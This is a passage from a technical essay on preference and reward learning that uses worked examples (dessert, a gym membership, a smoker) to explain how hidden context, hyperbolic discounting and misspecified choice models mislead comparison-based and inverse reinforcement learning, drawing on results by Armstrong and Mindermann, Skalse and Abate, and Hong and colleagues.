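A fit can be misleading even with only two options, where preferences can't form a circle. Suppose someone picks dessert over fruit 90% of the time when tired and 20% of the time when rested, and the log doesn't record how tired they were. If 70% of the observations come from tired moments, dessert wins 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 20% = 69% of the time in the log, and the fitted gap is ln(69/31), or +0.80 in favour of dessert. If only 30% come from tired moments, dessert wins 41% of the time and the gap is −0.36, in favour of fruit.

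The person has the same tastes in both logs, but the fitted preference changes sign once tired moments make up more than 43% of the observations. An app that people mostly open late in the evening would therefore learn that they want dessert. Neither fitted score matches the person's preference at any moment, because the gap is +2.2 when they are tired and −1.4 when they are rested.

Siththaranjan and colleagues call such a circumstance hidden context, meaning anything that affects the choices but is not an input to the reward model. The term covers differences within one person, such as preferences that depend on the day of the week, as well as disagreement between annotators. Comparisons don't contain enough information to ensure that the fitted scores rank the options by their average value over all the circumstances. Suppose someone always eats whichever food is better that evening, and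 dessert is better than fruit by 1 point on 70% of evenings. If fruit is better by 1 point on the other evenings, dessert is better by 0.4 on average. If fruit is instead better by 10 points on those evenings, perhaps because the person has a race the next morning, fruit is better by 2.3 on average. The record of choices is the same in both cases, so no algorithm can rank the two foods correctly in both. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that every method that learns from comparisons alone faces cases like this, even with unlimited data.

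Siththaranjan and colleagues also simulated a case with many options, numbered from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 is always worth its number. An option of 0.8 or more is worth twice its number half the time and nothing otherwise, so its average value is also its number. Option 0.9 is better on average than option 0.7, but it wins only about half of its comparisons, because it loses to nearly everything when it is worth nothing. Option 0.7 wins about 80%. The fitted scores followed the Borda count closely and departed from the average values. A learner would therefore steer this person away from the options that are best for them on average. Whether that is bad depends on how much they mind the risk, which the comparisons don't show either.

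Tiredness plausibly impairs a person's judgement, but a sensible person can also look inconsistent when the record of her choices omits a relevant circumstance. In an example from Amartya Sen, a polite dinner guest takes nothing when the basket holds one apple and takes an apple when it holds two. The record shows her choosing nothing over an apple and an apple over nothing, with both available each time, which violates the weak axiom. She likes apples in both cases but thinks it rude to take the last one.

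Suppose her host records 100 dinners. The basket holds a single apple at 60 of them and more than one at the other 40. She takes an apple only at those 40, so the fitted score of taking an apple relative to taking nothing is ln(40/60), or −0.41. A household robot with this objective would stop buying apples for her, even though she wanted one at every dinner.

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, add the norm to the theory. For each menu, they list the options that the norm forbids and compare the person's choice only with the options that remain. Taking nothing from the one-apple basket then doesn't show whether she likes apples, because the norm forbade taking the only one. When she takes an apple from the fuller basket, she reveals that she prefers an apple to nothing, and her two choices no longer contradict each other.

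The repair works only if the analyst already knows the norm. Bossert and Suzumura's definition allows any list of forbidden options, so an analyst could explain any record of choices by supposing that a norm forbade everything the person didn't choose. This supports what Sen (1993) argued from such cases in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, that one cannot decide whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

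### A plan abandoned halfway

In the next case, one person takes a sequence of actions, and the learner's mistake is about time. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) describes someone deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards 30. Going home at any point has a reward of 0 and ends the sequence. The person discounts hyperbolically, so a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its full value.

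Before buying, the whole plan is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1,

which is better than going home, so the person buys the membership. One step later, everything that remains has moved closer, and exercising is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1.

Going home is now better. The person has paid for a membership and doesn't use it.

The reversal happens because the relative weight of the last two steps changes as they get closer. At the start, a point of benefit counts for two-thirds as much as a point of effort, so 30 points of benefit outweigh up to 20 points of effort. Once the exercise is the next thing to do, a point of benefit counts for only half as much, so the same 30 points outweigh only up to 15. Under exponential discounting, each further step of delay multiplies a reward by the same factor γ, so this relative weight never changes. Only exponential discounting guarantees that a person will never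 reverse a plan merely because time has passed.

Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes it. A learner that does so, and that also takes the person to be choosing optimally, sees someone buy a membership and go home. With the reward for going home fixed at 0, it has to conclude that

- exercise + γ · benefits ≤ 0, because the person went home when they could have exercised;
- buying ≥ 0, because the person bought a membership that led to nothing else.

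The learner infers that the person doesn't mind buying memberships and thinks the benefits of exercise aren't worth the effort. The true reward for buying is −1, which the learner has ruled out whatever value of γ it uses.

Allowing for random mistakes doesn't help. Suppose the person's choices follow a Boltzmann model with β = 1. At the first step, buying looks 1 point better than going home, so they buy 73% of the time. At the second step, exercising looks 1 point worse than going home, so they exercise only 27% of the time. The learner correctly infers that exercising was 1 point worse at the second step. It then assumes the person foresaw this at the first step and expected to gain nothing further from a membership. Since they usually bought one anyway, it gives buying a reward of +1. A system that pursued this objective would renew the membership every year and never suggest going to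 the gym.

Skalse and Abate call this person naïve, because the person plans as if they will follow through. A resolute person with the same rewards and discounting would buy the membership and exercise. A sophisticated person would foresee giving up and go straight home without buying. The same wants can therefore produce three different records of behavior, and an exponential learner will draw a different conclusion from each. Skalse and Abate prove that the difficulty arises well beyond this example, and even a learner that knows how the person discounts can't avoid it entirely.

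### Why more data does not help

More data reduces random error but does not resolve these conflicts. With 100 independent observations of the dessert eater, 70% of them from tired moments, the fitted gap of +0.80 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.42. With 10,000 observations, the margin shrinks to about 0.04, but the estimate stays near 0.80 because the larger log has the same share of tired moments.

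More data doesn't change the result for the circle either. With 30,000 comparisons of A and B and 10,000 of each other pair, the gap between A and B is still 0.71. In the gym, the reward for buying gets closer to +1 as data accumulate. In each case the fit converges on the best answer the model allows, which differs from the truth when the model is wrong.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) demonstrates this with two sets of artificial choices. The first set followed the Bradley–Terry formula and the second did not, but the closest Bradley–Terry scores were the same for both. For the first set, the average error in the predicted choice rates fell from 6.9 percentage points at 128 samples to 2.8 at 131,072. For the second, the scores approached the same values as the sample grew, but the predicted rates stayed further from the true ones.

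Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores still rank the options correctly by average value if a hidden influence shifts the value of every option independently, with the same spread of shifts for each. Mood might work like this if it made people slightly misjudge everything on the menu. Tiredness doesn't, because it consistently pushes people towards dessert.

A developer can resolve these conflicts by also recording the circumstances of each choice. If the log includes tiredness, the developer can fit one score for tired moments and another for rested ones. If it includes how many apples were in the basket, the guest's choices no longer look inconsistent. The developer still has to decide whether the system should follow the preferences a person has when tired or when rested.

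### Models that keep the circle

Munos and colleagues train a preference model, which takes two answers together and estimates the probability that people prefer one to the other. Unlike a model that gives each answer one score, it can represent a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, its estimates also don't depend on how often each pair appears in the data, which removes the problem in the table of rankings.

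A preference model doesn't determine which answer to give, however, so Munos and colleagues add a rule for choosing. They imagine a game in which two players each submit an answer and the person picks the one they prefer. The chatbot should play the Nash equilibrium, a way of choosing answers that no other way beats more than half the time. In the circle of 80% preferences, that means giving each of A, B and C a third of the time.

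They defend such mixtures mainly as a way to serve a population. If three groups of people each have a different favourite, a mixture gives every group something, while a single score gives everyone the same answer. The defence is weaker when the circular choices are all one person's. Whichever answer she gets, there is another that she would pick over it 80% of the time. The adviser who always chose the meeting place nearest to her classroom also had circular majorities. Choosing among the three places at random would suit her only one day in three, so it would be much better to ask where she was teaching that day.

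The equilibrium can also order the options very differently from the scores it replaces. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 70% of the time. A has the best average, at 60%, followed by C at 55% and B at 35%, so Bradley–Terry fitted to equal numbers of comparisons ranks A first. The equilibrium assigns probability 4/7 to C, 2/7 to B and 1/7 to A. C does well because it loses only narrowly to B, whereas A's high average comes from beating B heavily. Both rules use the same choices, and those choices alone cannot determine which rule is right.

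Munos and colleagues also tried their method on summarising text, with a large language model as the judge. The judge preferred the best version to ordinary RLHF about 60% of the time. They stress that the experiment was an illustration and not a fair contest. Since no person judged the summaries, it also gives little evidence about whether people with circular preferences would be happier with a mixture.

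Statisticians have usually tried to keep a ranking and modify the model to allow for cycles. Spearing and colleagues add an adjustment for each pair of baseball teams to the difference in skill, and let many pairs share the same adjustment to limit how many the model must estimate. In all nine seasons they studied, this predicted unseen games better than Bradley–Terry. An earlier approach gives each option a position on a plane instead of a single score. According to *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), this can represent people who judge different pairs by different qualities, but it doesn't produce a final ranking.

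*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) makes the separation exact. When the choice rate for every pair is known, there is only one way to split the log-odds into a consistent ranking and a circular flow. In the lopsided example above, the ranking gives A a score of 0.45, C 0.15 and B −0.60. The circular flow adds 1.15 to the log-odds of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. The two parts sum to the log-odds for all three choice rates.

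*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds this split into a reward model for chatbots. The model gives each answer an ordinary score and a short list of further numbers, which it combines for each pair so that swapping the answers reverses the sign of the result. On RewardBench 2, which tests how well reward models pick out good answers, this raised average accuracy from 55.9% with Bradley–Terry to 57.6% for a small model, and from 70.1% to 71.0% for a larger one. The gains are modest, and because the benchmark already specifies the good answers, it can't test what to do when a person's choices form a cycle.

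The separation was also less complete in practice than in theory. The second part is purely circular only if the further numbers average zero over all answers. Huang and colleagues found averages of about 0.13 and −0.51 in one trained model, and acknowledge that the circular part may contain some of the ranking. The theory also weights all possible answers equally, and a different weighting would generally produce a different ranking.

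Even with a perfect split, the developer must still decide how much each part should count. Huang and colleagues start training with the ranking part alone and gradually add the circular part until both count equally, which moves the model towards the Nash equilibrium. In the lopsided example, a model trained only on the ranking part would always give answer A, but at the equilibrium it would give A one time in seven.

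## Proofs that choices alone cannot separate wants from mistakes

In the gym and dessert examples, the learner went wrong because it assumed the wrong choice model. A learner could try to infer the choice model too, by watching a person to work out both what they want and how they go wrong in pursuing it. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asks how well this could work with unlimited data. He imagines a learner that has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and that must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the "easy goal inference problem" because real learners have neither the table nor the computing power, and he thinks it remains wide open.

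For someone who smokes but says they want to quit, the table would include every cigarette and every remark about quitting, without marking which are mistakes. Christiano points out that accuracy, the usual test of a model, does not help here, because a perfectly accurate model of a person lets a machine imitate that person but not do better. To do better, the machine must discard the mistakes, which could be either the smoking or the talk of quitting.

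Christiano accepts that simple models of error are good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they are good enough for designing a city or running a company. He also doubts that a complete science of the brain would solve the problem, since the most principled answer to what the brain is optimising may be "reproductive success", which is not the answer researchers are looking for.

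### Any behaviour fits any objective

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalised this worry as theorems. They write R for a reward function and π for a person's policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation. They call a choice model a planner, p. It takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, biases and lapses. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's behaviour if p(R) = π. The theorems assume that the learner already knows π completely, so it has nothing left to observe.

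Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

The proof takes one line. Let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π.

That planner describes someone whose behaviour has nothing to do with what they want, which is hard to take seriously. But more believable planners conflict in the same way. The smoker may want to quit and give in to cravings, or may want to smoke and tell people what they like to hear. Both accounts predict every cigarette and every remark. A Bayesian learner that wants to know how probable the behaviour is under a given reward function has to average over planners,

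P(π | R) = the sum over p of P(π | R, p) · P(p),

and it can't do this without a prior P(p). Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that no statement about what is the case implies what ought to be.

The same thing happens when choices involve chance. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* sets the log-odds of choosing option i over option j at β(v_i − v_j) + η, where v is an option's value, β is how closely the person attends to the difference, and η is a default pull towards i regardless of value. Any proposed values can fit the choices if η is set to make up the difference. Someone who smokes on 95 days out of 100 has log-odds of 2.9 for smoking. With β = 1, smoking could be 2.9 points better with no default, or abstaining could be 5 points better with a default of 7.9 towards smoking, and more data cannot show which is true.

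Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. For example, watching a person in only one environment leaves their reward unclear, but *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a proof that two sufficiently different environments can determine it up to a constant. Such proofs take the choice model as given, whereas *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) examines whether a user's bias can be identified from behaviour at all. Interventions such as raising the price of cigarettes can rule out some explanations of a smoker's choices if the form of the bias is already assumed. But the theorem holds even for a complete policy, which already includes how the smoker would respond to every price.

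### What acting on the wrong objective can cost

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the possible damage by regret, in a technical sense unrelated to the emotion. A machine's regret is the total reward that the best available policy would have earned, minus the total its own policy earns, both scored by the person's true reward function:

Reg(policy, R) = V_R(best policy) − V_R(policy).

Whatever policy a machine follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the worst regret that any policy could suffer under any reward function. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* for machines that receive a distorted reward signal. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to human behaviour by treating it as a distorted signal of what people want.

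The proof compares a reward function R with its negative, −R. By the first theorem, the person's behaviour is compatible with both. R is chosen so that the total rewards of the best and worst policies, M and m, are as far apart as possible. If the machine's policy earns V under R, its regret is M − V. Under −R, the policy that was worst becomes best and earns −m, while the machine earns −V, so its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, the largest possible regret, so at least one of them is at least half that amount.

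Suppose a household robot decides each day whether to restock the smoker's cigarettes. Restocking scores +1 if the smoker wants to smoke and −1 if they want to quit, and not restocking scores the reverse. Over 30 days the worst possible regret is 60 points, which a robot that always restocks will reach if the smoker wants to quit. A robot that tosses a coin each day has an expected regret of 30 whether the smoker wants to smoke or quit. No robot can guarantee a lower expected regret than that, however long it watches the smoker.

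This result concerns guarantees, which must hold for every conceivable reward function, however improbable. The expected regret can still be small if the developer has good reason to think that one of the two mirror images is far more probable than the other.

### Why simple explanations do no better

Scientists face a similar problem when they fit a curve to data. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, so scientists choose a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to argue that this strategy, known as Occam's razor, fails to separate wants from mistakes. They measure an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it, called its Kolmogorov complexity.

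Any compatible pair yields π once a program applies p to R. If that step takes 100 bits and the shortest program for π takes a million, no compatible pair can be shorter than 999,900 bits. Three strange pairs come close to this floor, because each consists of the program for π with a little code wrapped around it:

- The indifferent planner with zero reward. Every action has a reward of 0, and the planner returns π regardless.
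- The greedy planner with a reward for whatever was done. In each situation, the action that π takes has a reward of 1 and all others have 0. The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The anti-greedy planner with the negative of that reward. The action that π takes has a reward of −1 and all others have 0. The planner picks the lowest.

A fourth pair, (−p, −R), reverses both parts of the true pair, (p, R). The planner −p treats each reward function as if it were its opposite, so −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, because the two minus signs cancel. The reversed pair therefore predicts the same behaviour but attributes the opposite wants to the person. It is also about as short as the true pair, since finding the smallest number takes no more code than finding the largest.

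Now take a smoker who lights up whenever a craving comes, and who says "I want to quit" whenever a friend asks.

| Explanation | What the smoker wants | How they choose | What a machine serving that want would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | To quit | Pursue it, but give in to cravings | Help them quit |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Smoke and talk of quitting regardless | Anything at all |
| Greedy | To smoke when craving and to say "I want to quit" when asked | Flawlessly | Supply cigarettes and leave the talk alone |
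| Anti-greedy | To do anything except those two things | Always pick the worst action | Take away the cigarettes and stop them saying they want to quit |
| Reversed | To go on smoking | Work against it, but slip when craving | Keep them smoking |

On the reversed account, throwing the packet away one evening was a failure, and each cigarette the smoker has had since was a lucky accident.

When someone faces the same choice repeatedly, the standard method, which assumes Boltzmann rationality, returns a softened form of the greedy pair. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that the Boltzmann model fits any behaviour perfectly if the reward of each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. For the person who smokes on 95% of days, this gives a reward of −0.05 for smoking and −3.00 for abstaining. The gap is 2.9, the same as the Bradley–Terry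 formula gives.

Armstrong and Mindermann must still show that the ordinary explanation is more complex than these rivals, which they conjecture and argue for but do not prove. From the ordinary pair, one can calculate how far each of the smoker's actions falls short of what the smoker wants, which gives a map of all the smoker's mistakes. In the strange pairs this map is trivial, because either no action is a mistake or every action is an equally bad one. A realistic map needs a great deal of detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and a full map would have to include the size of every such effect. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's views of what counts as a mistake vary with culture and with how the question is phrased, and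 that philosophers and economists have long failed to find a simple rule.

These arguments establish that the ordinary pair is long, as expected for complicated behaviour. They would need to establish that it is longer than the shortest program for the behaviour. If the smoker's brain really does work out what would be good for them and a craving then overrides that judgement, the shortest program may go through the same steps. Similarly, simplicity has been useful in physics even though one can "explain" the universe with empty initial conditions and a law that lists every event.

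A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that published the paper, objected that the submitted version had not justified its assumption about complexity, but found the reply convincing. The reviewer also worried that the constants hidden in "about as simple" could be large. Large constants can matter, because under a standard simplicity prior each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so an explanation that is 20 bits longer starts out about a million times less likely. Even without the complexity assumption, a learner that prefers simplicity has almost no reason to choose the ordinary pair over its reverse, because anything that shortens one also shortens the other.

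### Changing the measure of simplicity

The length of a program depends on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the program "0" outputs the true pair and every rival takes millions of symbols. For any two languages, translating programs from one to the other adds at most a fixed length, but that length can be arbitrarily large depending on the languages. Their result therefore covers only languages in which a few basic operations are short, such as applying a planner to a reward function or reversing the signs of both, which is probably true of ordinary programming languages.

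In English, "She wants to quit but can't" is far shorter than a description of the anti-greedy pair. It is short because English speakers already share an understanding of wanting and of being unable to, which a programmer would have to write out. Measuring simplicity in English therefore includes the missing assumption in the meanings of the words.

Penalising slow programs doesn't help much either. With five possible actions, the greedy pair's planner would ordinarily run the policy five times to score them all, but if it can read the reward function's code, it can find the policy inside and run it once. The indifferent pair doesn't need this shortcut. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function favours the zero reward, and limiting only that of the planner favours the greedy one. If the two must be equally complex, one can use the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy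 pair in the rest. In a note on a post by Armstrong, Rohin Shah cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. It does not clearly extend to regularisation, the techniques engineers use to keep models simple, though he thinks it suggests that those would fail too.

A reader's comment on *Reward learning summary* proposes favouring planners that would earn a high average reward across random reward functions. This counts against the indifferent planner, which does no better than chance, and the anti-greedy planner, which does worse. But the greedy planner does very well wherever immediate rewards are what count. Because the rule favours competent planners, it also pushes the learner towards treating each cigarette as a successful choice.

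Another reader replied to Armstrong's post that a few everyday examples would be enough to rule out the wrong reward functions. That morning he had used a knife to make a sandwich rather than stab himself, which seems to rule out the reversed and anti-greedy explanations. Armstrong answered that many other wrong reward functions would remain, and that giving enough examples to eliminate them all would amount to writing the right one by hand. The reader was not convinced, and nobody in the exchange had a worked-out set of constraints to test.

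### Speech, brains and shared judgement

The theorem also covers the smoker's statement that they want to quit, because speech is part of the policy. In *Normative assumptions regret*, Armstrong gives the example of someone who receives either a sword or an iPhone by chance, and says they are happy with the sword and unhappy with the phone. If the learner assumes that expressions of regret are truthful, it can conclude that this person prefers the sword, but not that they are rational. They may have wanted the sword, meant to lie about it, and told the truth by mistake.

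Suppose the person can also influence which gift they get, and tries to get the sword. The botched-lie account now needs a planner that succeeds at getting things but fails at talking about them. That planner is more complex, so with the assumption about regret in place, preferring simpler explanations finally helps. But the assumption has exceptions. People thank a beloved relative for presents they dislike, and a smoker may tell a doctor one thing and a colleague on a cigarette break another. Specifying when to believe what people say brings back much of the complexity that the assumption removed.

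Evidence from inside the body adds information that choices alone don't provide, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker with Bob. She has a full house that only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. She calls, and two exactly opposite wants could explain why. She may want the money, and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose.

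If someone could read Alice's thinking as a program, they could tell the cases apart by checking whether she calls when her estimated chance of winning is above or below one half. But they would have to know which variable represents that chance, and the variables in a brain are not labeled. Similarly, a scan might show a craving before each of the smoker's cigarettes, but it would not settle whether the craving is a want or something that interferes with one.

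Sometimes even fully understanding an agent's mechanism isn't enough to tell what it wants. Armstrong describes an agent whose whole program is to keep pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then to press a second button. The switch may coerce an agent that likes the first button, free an agent that always liked the second, or change the agent's tastes. A pill that stopped the smoker from smoking would raise the same three possibilities.

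Yet people judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Almost everyone, for example, regards the effect of the social security digits as a bias. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour alone. Those assumptions could supply much of the information that choices lack. But agreement is weakest in some of the cases where a learner most needs it. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about which answers to Allais's problems were rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. In the experiments by Herweg and colleagues, too, many people stood by choices that others would call errors.

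### Normative assumptions

Armstrong calls anything that distinguishes between two pairs with the same behaviour a normative assumption. It can be a prior, or an extra update the learner makes when it sees a certain kind of evidence. Suppose a learner thinks a smoker is equally likely to want to quit but give in, or to want to smoke but say otherwise. No record of the smoker's behaviour will change those odds. If the developer decides that regret voiced in private should count as nine-to-one evidence that the smoker is sincere, the probability that the smoker wants to quit rises to 90%. A more cynical developer could reach 10% from the same record. Since no observation can show which developer is right, Armstrong regards such assumptions as part of the definition of what a person wants.

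Boltzmann rationality is a strong normative assumption. It fixes the planner in advance and leaves only the reward function to infer. One can also fix the reward function and infer the rest. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a study that assumed professional tennis players wanted to win, and used their serves to infer what they believed about their chances. Few people would dispute that assumption, but it is hard to think of an equally safe one about what smokers want.

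A more ambitious idea is resource rationality, which treats people as making the best use of limited time and brainpower. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests it as a starting assumption that might avoid the impossibility result. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that it could in theory explain many biases as sensible shortcuts in the environments where people evolved. But they think it would be extremely difficult to apply in practice and would assume that people's goals roughly match evolution's, which they don't.

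It is unclear how much a developer would have to assume. In *Normative assumptions need not be complex*, Armstrong describes a short program that searches an agent's source code for one component that scores histories and another that uses those scores to choose actions. If it finds both, it returns the scoring component as the agent's reward function, however long that component is. A short assumption can therefore single out a very complicated objective, at least in tidily written software. If the program were run on a human brain, it would find nothing and return a reward of zero. In *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning*, Armstrong guesses that a few assumptions will be enough for people too, though perhaps more than some optimists expect.

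*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts the impossibility result and proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the developer already knows what people want, so that a learner can learn how their actions relate to their wants. To apply this to cigarettes, the learner would have to assume that the smoker makes mistakes with them in the same way as in those tasks.

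## Proofs of how far a wrong choice model can mislead

Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result applies to a learner that has no information about how a person chooses. Developers usually assume a choice model they know is somewhat wrong and hope it is close enough. That hope is reasonable only if a small error in the choice model leads to a small error in the inferred reward. Researchers have proved some theorems that support this condition and others that count against it.

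### A person built to mislead

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, describe what a person wants by a list of numbers, θ, such as the value of reaching a goal. The learner picks the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable under the assumed choice model, and its error is the squared distance between that θ and the true one. The error in the choice model is the KL divergence, which for a single choice is

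the sum over actions a of P_true(a) · ln[P_true(a) / P_assumed(a)].

The divergence is zero if the assumed probabilities are exactly right. If someone takes the first of two snacks 60% of the time and the model predicts 50%, the divergence is 0.02.

Hong and colleagues' first theorem applies where actions vary continuously, like pressure on a pedal. They prove that for any assumed model, any record of actions and any divergence, however small, there is a possible person who stays within that divergence of the model in every situation, but for whom the learner's squared error is more than half the largest possible. The recorded actions are even the ones this person was most likely to take.

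In one example, a person picks a number a between 0 and 1 and gets a reward of a^θ · (1 − a)^(1 − θ). The person wants low numbers when θ is near 0 and high numbers when it is near 1. The learner assumes Boltzmann rationality, which is correct except that when θ is below 0.001, the person is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick from a tiny interval around one particular number. Suppose that number is 0.99 and the learner sees only one choice, 0.99. The learner then infers that θ is close to 1 when it is really close to 0. Yet if the interval is a trillionth wide, the person picks from it only about once in 1,700 choices, and the divergence between the person's actual choice probabilities and the learner's model is about 0.01.

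Hong and colleagues regard this person as contrived, because the quirk falls exactly on the recorded action and leaves similar actions as unlikely as before. The theorem also allows the person to be chosen to fit the record. If the same person kept choosing, nearly all of their later choices would come from outside the interval, and the learner would correct itself. The result therefore rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible record, but does not show that a nearly correct model usually misleads.

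### When a small error stays small

Their second theorem gives a guarantee on average. Under a condition called strong log-concavity,

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × divergence.

The divergence is an average over the situations the person meets, and c is a positive number that comes from the condition. Halving the error in the choice model halves the limit on the error in the reward.

With unlimited data, the learner picks the θ with the highest score, where the score is the average log-probability that the assumed model gives to the person's actions. No model can score higher than the person's true probabilities, and the assumed model with the true θ scores lower than those by exactly the divergence, D. The learner's θ can therefore score at most D higher than the true one. If x is the distance between the two, strong log-concavity means that the true θ scores at least (c/2)x² lower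 than the learner's. So (c/2)x² ≤ D, which rearranges to the theorem.

The condition requires the log-probability of every action, plotted against θ, to bend downwards everywhere by at least c. The curve can therefore have at most one peak and no straight stretches. In Hong and colleagues' example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla must not switch to vanilla because chocolate has become even better.

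Sensible behaviour can break this rule. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid on which moving up is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Moving up is the best choice when θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between, so a competent person will stop moving up as θ rises and later start again. Similarly, a smoker might smoke less as quitting begins to matter to them, but more once it matters so much that the worry brings on cravings. If someone's addiction is so strong that they smoke equally often however much they want to quit, the curve is flat and no positive c works.

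Even Boltzmann rationality meets the condition only if the gap between rewards is bounded. With two options and β = 1, the curvature is P(1 − P), where P is the probability of choosing the first option. This is 0.25 when P is 50% but only about 0.05 when P is 95%, because very lopsided choices reveal little about the exact size of the gap.

Suppose someone is indifferent between two snacks but takes the nearer one 60% of the time out of habit. The learner infers a gap of 0.41 instead of 0, a squared error of 0.16. If gaps always lie between −3 and 3, c is about 0.045 and the theorem limits the squared error to about 0.9, well above the actual error.

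The smoker who smokes on 95% of days is much further from the model. If abstaining is really 2 points better for them, Boltzmann rationality predicts that they smoke on only 12% of days. The divergence is 1.8, and the theorem's limit on the squared error is over 80, but the squared error can't exceed 36 anyway when gaps lie between −3 and 3. The theorem isn't useful for this person because the assumed model is too inaccurate.

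Hong and colleagues also work out how much divergence particular biases can cause. If the person discounts at a rate γ* and the learner assumes γ′, the divergence is at most

2 · |A| · R_max · |γ′ − γ*| / [(1 − γ′)(1 − γ*)],

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest possible reward. A similar formula covers people with false beliefs about their surroundings, such as those who overestimate their control over chance events. Both limits shrink to zero as the error does, but they can be very loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and rates of 0.9 and 0.89, the limit on the divergence is 3.6. To bring it down to the 0.02 of the snack example, the rates would have to agree to within about 0.00005.

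### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, judge an inferred reward by the behaviour it leads to. Their weaker standard requires it to have the same best policies as the true reward, while the stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order. They assume unlimited data, so the learner knows exactly how often the person takes each action in each situation.

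A learner that assumes perfect optimality fails even the weaker standard under any misspecification. It infers that the actions a person takes are better than all the others, so if the person ever chooses a worse action, the learner treats the mistake as a preference.

Boltzmann rationality tolerates more kinds of mistakes. It leads to the correct optimal policies for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often, whatever pattern their mistakes follow. The smoker who wants to quit doesn't meet these conditions, because they choose to smoke most often.

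Skalse and Abate prove that, under the stricter standard, a Boltzmann learner can tolerate an error in β but no other error in its choice model. An error in β is harmless because it rescales every reward equally. A learner that assumes β = 1 reads the smoker's log-odds of 2.9 as a gap of 2.9 points, while one that assumes β = 2 reads them as a gap of about 1.5 points. Every other gap also halves, so the order of the rewards stays the same.

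That argument holds only if β is the same in every situation. Suppose a person faces two unrelated choices and picks the better option 73% of the time in both. They made the first choice when alert, with a β of 1 and a gap of 1 point between the options, and the second when tired, with a β of 0.1 and a gap of 10 points. A learner that assumes a constant β will infer equal gaps. It will still identify the better option in each choice, but if a machine can secure only one of them, the inferred gaps will give it no reason to favor the second, which matters ten times as much.

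### Moving reward from one step to another

The discount rate is a more delicate matter, because different rewards can produce exactly the same behaviour. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a way to construct such rewards, known as potential-based reward shaping. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, and change the reward for going from s to s′ by action a to

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

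Entering a state adds γΦ to the reward, and leaving it one step later subtracts Φ. The later change is discounted by γ, so the two cancel.

For example, suppose someone can buy bread, which is worth 0, or make dough tonight and bake it tomorrow. The reward is −1 for making dough and 2 for baking. With γ = 0.9, home baking is worth −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8, and a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 will choose it 69% of the time. Now let Φ be 100 for the state of having dough and 0 for every other state. The reward for making dough rises by 90 to 89, and the reward for baking falls by 100 to −98. Home baking is still worth 89 − 0.9 × 98 = 0.8, so the person still chooses it 69% of the time.

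The rewards stop being equivalent if the discount rate changes even slightly:

| Φ for having dough | Reward for making dough | Reward for baking | Value of home baking at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 89 | −98 | 0.80 | −0.18 |
| −100 | −91 | 102 | 0.80 | 1.82 |

Going from 0.9 to 0.91 changes the effect of shaping by −0.01 × Φ. That can outweigh everything else in the reward if Φ is large enough.

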